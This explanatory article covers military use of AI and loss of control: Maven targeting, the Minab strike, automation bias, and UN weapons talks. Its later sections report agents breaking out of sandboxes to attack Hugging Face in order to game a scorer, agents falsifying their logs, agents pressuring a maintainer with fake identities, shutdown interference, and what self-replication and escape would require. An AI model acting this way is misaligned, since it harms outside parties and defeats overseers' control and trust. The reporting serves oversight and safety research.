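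The fear that a state could turn a commercial product into a weapon has some basis in image recognition. According to CSIS, the American drone maker Skydio first developed its tracking software in 2014 so that consumer drones could follow athletes. It later adapted the software for the military, and Ukraine now uses its drones to find targets for other weapons.

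## Target selection and the human decision to fire

Commercial language models have so far played a bigger role in choosing targets than in flying weapons. During the 2026 war with Iran, American staff used Anthropic's Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which collects intelligence, proposes targets and suggests how to strike them. The Pentagon says people then decide what to attack. If so, Maven is decision support rather than an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions, but outsiders can't easily tell how much those people really decide.

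### How language models reached Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone footage than they could watch. The early program used image recognition to find objects of interest. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that Google was the first contractor, that more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and that Google then let the contract expire. Palantir took over the work in 2024.

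By then Maven had grown into a general system for planning strikes that shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications on one screen. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software. Maven's users could then ask questions in ordinary English, so people without specialist training could use the system.

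Searching and summarising are the least controversial uses. But Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A military lawyer who reads such a draft may be reviewing a strike using text written by the same system that recommended it.

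The accounts differ on how many targets came from Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Military Times, relying on The Washington Post, says only that "the software" generated hundreds of strike coordinates, and Maven contains a lot of software besides Claude. Maven's image recognition, for example, identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Pentagon data that Military Times cites, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of Claude's rankings.

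Official statements about the war contain much less detail. Newsmax reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. None of the anonymous accounts contradicts him on this, and nobody has reported that Maven launched a strike by itself. But Cooper didn't say how long people spent on each target or what they looked at.

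Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't seem to have ruled out Claude's work in Maven, since people approved the strikes. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with other companies' models, but that doesn't stop people from relying too heavily on the system's suggestions.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. UN investigators counted 157 dead, about 123 of them children, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Other counts differ somewhat. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound.

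On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. David Petraeus, the retired general in the headline, was giving his opinion, not reporting a finding.

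Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed people. In March, former officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the compound probably came from a list of targets that analysts had compiled over decades. Military lawyers can examine such a list, and reviewers normally check the targets again a day or two before a strike.

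The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) explains how the error may have persisted despite those checks. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official database from which the military develops its targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

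Bloomberg later reported on the inquiry, again citing unnamed officials. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the officials listed outdated intelligence, cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and too much reliance on AI. No one from those teams had reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't.

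Bloomberg's account conflicts less with Albergotti's than the headlines suggest. If people record a school as a naval base and nobody corrects the entry, the software can recommend the school as a target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg did report such a recommendation for the school site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. This suggests that the officers who expected Maven to make such checks in February had misunderstood what it could do.

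No one has proven that AI caused the Minab school strike. The inquiry reportedly names over-reliance on AI as one factor among several, and the public can't yet check that finding. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Armies also made such mistakes before they had AI. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, told The Western Journal's source that American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of bad map information.

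Albergotti argues that AI might even have prevented the deaths, since an internet search would have turned up the school. That is plausible, but only if someone had built such a check into the process and taken its warnings seriously.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The finding concerns an indiscriminate attack, so it doesn't depend on whether the officers got the wrong information from a computer or on paper. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. In June President Trump had said that he didn't think the United States was to blame.

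### When approval stops being a decision

Cooper's statement could be accurate even if the approvals meant very little, because an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button has still approved the strike. To make a real decision, a reviewer needs time to examine the target, some information that did not come from the system recommending it, and the freedom to refuse without justifying every refusal to an impatient commander.

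Time is the easiest of these to work out. Take an invented headquarters where ten reviewers are always on duty, which on eight-hour shifts means employing thirty people. Over 24 hours they have this much time between them:

10 reviewers × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 14,400 minutes

If the software suggests 1,000 targets in that time, each gets 14.4 minutes. If it suggests 10,000, each gets about 86 seconds. Both figures assume that nobody takes a break.

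Suppose, again with invented percentages, that 5 per cent of the suggestions are wrong and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have 14 minutes but only 40 per cent when they have 86 seconds.

| Suggested targets in 24 hours | Time for each | Wrong suggestions | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds | 500 | 200 | 300 |

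When the number of suggestions rises tenfold, reviewers mistakenly approve thirty times as many, because there are more errors and they catch a smaller share of them. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers on duty at any time, and 300 in total, to spend 14.4 minutes on each of the 10,000 targets.

The real campaign in Iran reached the lower figure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, an average of a little over 400 a day for the month. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed the targets, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for Iran.

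The example also leaves out work done before the war. Analysts may have spent days on a fixed site years earlier, so a short final review isn't necessarily careless, but a target that appeared an hour ago has had no such earlier study. The earlier work helps only if it is still correct, and at Minab it wasn't. Each later reviewer saw a site that others had already accepted.

Software can increase the number of suggested targets within months, but training people to judge them takes years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon later cut its civilian-harm teams too. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had helped to shorten work on target lists from hours to minutes. That is harmless only if the time saved had not been used for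 useful checking.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported a precedent for very short reviews in Gaza. It quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examined each target independently. Lavender has not been reported to be a commercial language model.

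A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are approving targets without thinking, because the suggestions may be good. A commander could test the reviewers by planting some targets known to be wrong and counting how many they reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding false images of weapons to X-rays. None of the accounts of the Iran campaign mentions such a test.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the systems mainly serve to produce as many promising targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with winning. Even if the reviewers caught every error on the list, they would establish only that each target was lawful and correctly identified, not that hitting it would help end the war.

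### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The officers who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence would have made the second mistake.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both mistakes in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer that warned them of problems and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but the researchers made it miss some problems and give some wrong recommendations. When it missed a problem, the students using it overlooked the problem about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students working without it. When it gave a wrong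 recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, though their other instruments were fully reliable and showed that it was wrong.

The students were not pilots, and no lives were at stake. Trained officers might do better, though they are more likely to be tired and under pressure.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, tested a task closer to targeting. Participants saw eight pictures, each for less than a second and marked with a symbol as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer. When the robot contradicted them, they reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the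 second. Accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for first answers to about 50 per cent for final answers, no better than chance.

People in the experiment had only their memory to rely on, which makes deferring to the robot more reasonable than it sounds. A real reviewer can enlarge the satellite image or call the analyst who took the notes, but one with 86 seconds has little chance to do either. Haste would therefore make the real task more like the experiment.

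Automation bias also varies from person to person. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If that holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could increase automation bias, while thorough training might reduce it.

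These experiments don't show that people would choose targets better on their own. According to the Western Journal, Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, pointed in 2021 to an analysis of civilian deaths caused by American forces in Afghanistan. Misidentified targets accounted for roughly half of the deaths it examined. A system that identified people and buildings more accurately could save many lives, provided that its users also knew when it was likely to be wrong.

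### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had written with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst working for Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts along with public information, including details of a ship's cargo list. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a formal report, which circulated across the military.

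Armed troops were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, learned how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false", and another said it had "almost started a war", though China might have reacted to a boarding with no more than a furious protest.

CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. A defence official told The Daily Beast that the department doesn't comment on particular intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification.

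The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says in its introduction that an analyst misidentified the cargo, while The Indian Express says the chatbot did. The chatbot made the error and the analyst passed it on, so both descriptions fit the events. Lynch said a chatbot was not designed for such work and probably should not have been used for it.

This error entered long before anyone considered firing, so a rule about who may fire would not have caught it. The officers who planned the boarding had an ordinary-looking report and no obvious reason to doubt it. People stopped the operation only after the aircraft had taken off. The Indian Express also reports that the agencies have no single set of rules for using AI, and that one source knew of similar fabrications elsewhere in the intelligence community.

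### What American rules require

Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the American government has said that the meaning of "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer may exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot.

The directive does set requirements for building such a weapon. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. Developers must also reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

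Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a panel of three must approve them again before the military fields them. Both panels include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or overwhelming attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the separate legal review.

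The revision that Trump ordered in June could tighten or loosen any of these conditions, but they won't apply to Maven unless the Pentagon extends the directive to decision support. A panel of senior officials would review a weapon that chose ten targets by itself, but not software that suggested 1,000 targets to a tired officer. The laws of war still apply to the officer. They require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

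American targeting doctrine likewise makes commanders responsible for the decision. It also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab. Making vetting compulsory would be a modest change, and it would affect how armies use commercial models more directly than another definition of autonomy would.

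### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

Before the review conference in November 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

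The five-day conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The two-year mandate the member states finally agreed on also lets the expert group recommend the instrument's legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible.

A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, so the talks failed by his standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly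 committee a month earlier. That committee decides by majority vote, and its resolutions are not binding.

China has taken a different position from the other large military powers. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described these as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to expand their own abilities through learning. If a weapon needs all five features to count, China can support the ban and give up almost nothing, because few generals would want a weapon with even two or three of them.

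The treaty's supporters could negotiate outside the convention, without the states that object, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of a third.

A treaty about weapons that choose their own targets might also not cover software such as Maven, since a person approves the strikes. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban any autonomous weapon that people can't meaningfully control. If negotiators applied the same standard to decision-support software, they would have to define meaningful control, for instance by setting a minimum time for an officer to examine each target. Governments that plan to strike 1,000 targets in a day have little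 reason to agree to such a minimum.

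## Whether such a system could slip its owners' control

A state that stops approving each action relies on the system to stay within its orders and on its own ability to switch the system off. Either can fail, and people tend to call both kinds of failure "loss of control".

A system can make an error within its task, for example when a drone sent to destroy a tank hits a tractor. It can overreach by acting outside its task, such as by breaking into a company that wasn't on its list. Or it can resist by continuing to run while its owners try to stop it. Only resistance matches the Terminator films, in which a military computer system attacks the people who try to shut it down.

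Public definitions and counts mostly mix the three. In September 2026 a UN scientific panel described loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. On that definition, an agent that keeps overreaching is out of control even if it stops as soon as someone tells it to. The Loss of Control Observatory, set up with support from AISI, has counted more than 1,600 incidents since the start of 2026, the Russian magazine Profile reported. The observatory collects posts on the social network X about models that seem to deceive people or get round rules. In one case of overreach, far milder than the scenarios in films, an Australian's personal agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its owner.

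### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest known case of overreach is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past those limits and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

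Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed teams. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

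An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the problems were impossible to solve in the prescribed way, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

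The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to help all the agents cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI may have encouraged that inclination, since one of its researchers said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but checking this was outside the investigators' remit.

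Some agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always as obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since the trickery was aimed at the scorer. Their apparent motive is reassuring, but the falsified records would mislead a person relying on them just as easily.

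The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the period and could remove non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI was slow to notice the behaviour. It had appeared in the company's research systems in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The attackers were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was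 responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

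Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test, this wasn't true, and Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. Much of this was therefore an error within its task. But the three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Real-world effect | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
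|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised the systems as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then concluded it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

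Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (training a model to act as its makers intend). That description fits how each incident began, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because the model kept attacking a company after identifying it as real. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

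The British government had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

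AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI also attributed the behavior to the difficulty of the challenge, to some instructions that wrongly implied it had no legitimate solution, and to the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone. But some agents overreached even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI said it had never before seen agents try to deceive real people in this way.

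AISI then tried something similar in a simulation, where no real people could be affected. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed systems were in scope. This helped, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on other systems.

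Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A state that replaced a busy officer's approval with an automatic "yes" would create the same arrangement.

In OpenAI's own tests of ordinary browsing and office work, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised payments or getting round controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* complained that the launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut these results. Both sets of findings could well be right, because a model can behave better in office work and worse when told to hack,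 which is the setting that matters for a military hacking unit. AISI's main reservation about its own result is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of it.

### Whether any agent has resisted being stopped

None of the July incidents involved an agent fighting off an attempt to shut it down. But in two of the three, nobody was trying to, because nobody had noticed:

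| Incident | Who noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | Many of the agents' runs came to an end by 12 July, but the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems lasted past 13 July |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, up to three months later | One model stopped by itself, and the others carried on with the exercise |
| AISI's tests | AISI's security staff, during the tests | Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert |

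AISI's case is the only one of the three in which people noticed the activity and intervened while it was happening. The agents stopped when staff ended the runs.

Some of OpenAI's agents ended or crashed their own runs to gather information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a will to survive. Other agents persuaded them to do this, and several volunteered, even though it meant giving up their own chance of a good score. This doesn't show that agents would accept a shutdown ordered by people, since these agents ended their runs to help the group cheat.

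Laboratory tests provide some direct evidence that models can resist shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models, notably OpenAI's o3, interfered with a shutdown program in a simple test so that they could finish their work. They interfered much less often when instructed to allow the shutdown. An agent can therefore resist being switched off merely to finish its task, without caring about its own existence.

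### What an escaped model would need

A model's resistance matters little if its owners can shut it down. To escape them, it would have to run on computers they don't control, which is why researchers test whether models can copy themselves.

AISI's main test for this is *RepliBench*, introduced in 2025. It has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting up the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. The five models in the original study could do many of the component tasks but did not pose a credible threat. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's tests rose from under 5 to over 60 per cent in two years, but that AISI still thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

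AISI tests the skills separately, using imitation payment services and cloud providers where possible, so a score of 60 per cent is less alarming than it sounds. An agent would have to combine the skills without a serious mistake, and small errors have added up quickly in long hacking tests. *SOCK* (2025), another test of self-copying, criticised earlier tests for often leaving out whether the copy survives and who pays for the computing.

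The public scores are also old. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page lists a best result of 68 per cent, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had gone 13 months without an update, so none of the models in the July incidents appears to have a published score.

Palisade later had agents copy themselves from one machine to another. Live in the Future explains that the conditions favoured the agents. Palisade told them to replicate and let them run every command without review, and the target machines had weak software, suitable chips and no system for detecting intruders. In Palisade's simulator, one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 could become as many as 13,000 in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade stressed that this is a theoretical upper bound, not a forecast. In practice the copies would soon run out of unguarded machines able to run them.

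Hardware is the first obstacle. Ordinary malicious software can run on almost any office computer, but a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB of fast memory, which few machines outside data centres have. Moving 500 GB of weights also takes about 67 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second, and more than four and a half days if the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second. An agent built on an open-weight model does not have to copy its weights out, because anyone can download them, but it still needs somewhere to run them.

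The second obstacle is money, unless the model runs on stolen machines. In AISI's December test of OpenAI's newest models, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate of about $11 an hour, running one copy continuously for a year would cost about $95,000. A criminal gang could earn that, but there is little sign yet that an agent could do so unaided. During one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It then found a free way to continue, so a lack of money is more likely to slow an agent than to stop it.

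The escaped model would also have to avoid detection for months. In the December test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automatic protection but no people watching it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. METR published a report in May with the backing of four leading AI companies. According to SuanNi's summary of it in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, agents could secretly start limited deployments of their own inside a company, but these would not survive a thorough investigation.

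Sceptics argue that a model would have to meet several conditions at once. AI Democratic Governance cites METR's August 2025 judgement that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by spreading, partly because a model would have to be misaligned, escape, obtain resources and avoid shutdown. If each condition had an independent one in ten chance, the combined chance would be one in 10,000, but the conditions aren't independent. A model good enough at hacking to escape is probably also good at finding machines to run on. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5 since METR made its judgement.

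### How state ownership changes the risk

A government can impose stricter isolation than most companies. It can run a model on a network with no outside connection, limit access to staff with security clearances, and guard the building and its power supply. Such isolation would probably have prevented the Anthropic and AISI incidents, where the agents had an open connection to the internet.

Owners may think a system is isolated when it isn't, though. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents and failed, and Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that their tests had no internet access. A hacking agent also can't be fully isolated, because it needs a connection to its target, and it could escape through that connection. Isolation therefore suits a system that analyses intelligence much better than one that breaks into networks.

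Weapons are easier to contain because a drone's computer can't hold a large model and the drone stops flying when its battery runs out. Its software might attack the wrong target, perhaps with terrible results, but it has nowhere to escape to.

Several features of state ownership increase the risk that a hacking agent escapes control, including the removal of safeguards. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra must cover both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The same classifier can help with both, because it blocks an attack whether a person or the model started it. A state that switches it off so that its own officers can attack also loses protection against attacks that nobody ordered. If the state also retrains the model, it risks emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned on a narrow task spreads to unrelated ones.

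AISI's July tests are the closest public equivalent to such a unit, since a government body was running agents on hard hacking tasks with the classifiers off and the internet on. About 8.2 per cent of those runs included unsanctioned actions. If a state's agents overreached at the same rate, the chance of at least one such case in 20 operations would be:

1 − 0.918²⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

That figure comes from one unusual challenge with faulty instructions, so it is not a forecast. Anthropic found break-ins in only 6 of its 141,006 runs, a rate almost 2,000 times lower, although it counted only successful break-ins and AISI also counted attempts. The rate evidently depends heavily on the conditions, and a hacking unit's conditions would be more like AISI's. Parts of the NSA reportedly had access to Mythos 5, the model behind most of the actions AISI recorded, but there is no public evidence that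 it overreached there.

A spy agency wants its software to hide and to survive the victim's attempts to remove it. If the agency loses contact with an agent that has these orders, the agent may keep running and avoid everyone, including the agency, even if it has no will of its own. States have lost control of much simpler software. In 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that several governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine around the world and damaged companies in Russia as well.

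Secrecy would make such a failure harder to notice and to fix. OpenAI learned the full story partly because it could contact Hugging Face, but a spy agency could hardly ask a foreign ministry whether it had noticed a stray agent. Outside investigators need to know which model was running, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and METR also wants them to trace the behaviour to its training, according to The Decoder. Even OpenAI allowed only a narrow inquiry, which Fortune (2026) described as covering 7 to 13 July. A government could give inspectors security clearances, but they would still answer to that government.

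AISI's response shows that a state body can handle such a failure well. It stopped the tests quickly, published what had happened and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. But AISI exists to find and publicise these problems, while an intelligence service tends to keep them secret.

American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to create a single point from which someone could shut their systems down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). This would help with models that run on a company's own servers but do little about an open-weight model on a government's machines. The White House's June memorandum already bars companies from disabling, without approval, systems that American forces depend on. The agency running the system would then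 have the only off switch, so it would have to notice the problem itself.

### Whether the Terminator image helps

Some of the people closest to the incidents think the film gets the danger wrong. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The UN panel also rejected the science-fiction picture and treated loss of control as a practical question of whether people can still direct and stop a system. Panel member Qinghua Lu wants safeguards for the model and for the software and procedures around it.

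An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November shows how easily the film can distort people's view of an event. An agent wrote programs that would have secretly copied someone's outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. An official who expects a machine rebellion might see the agent as a spy, look for signs of hostility and miss a side effect like this one.

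Other researchers think the image is too comforting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the July break-ins "in a sense" AI's "first felony", according to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*. Soares and his colleagues expect that a much more capable system would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, unlike the machines in the films, which attack openly and fight people for years.

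One of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents in July were fairly easy to catch once people looked, but more capable ones may not be.

The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* examines how far the incidents support this stronger claim. The incidents show that agents do overreach, sometimes hundreds at once. They don't show a model trying to escape for good, and researchers disagree about the step from overreach to escape. The trend is worrying but covers only a short period. In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested behaved in a harmful or spontaneous way, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Within eight months, AISI's own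 agents were trying to deceive strangers on the internet.
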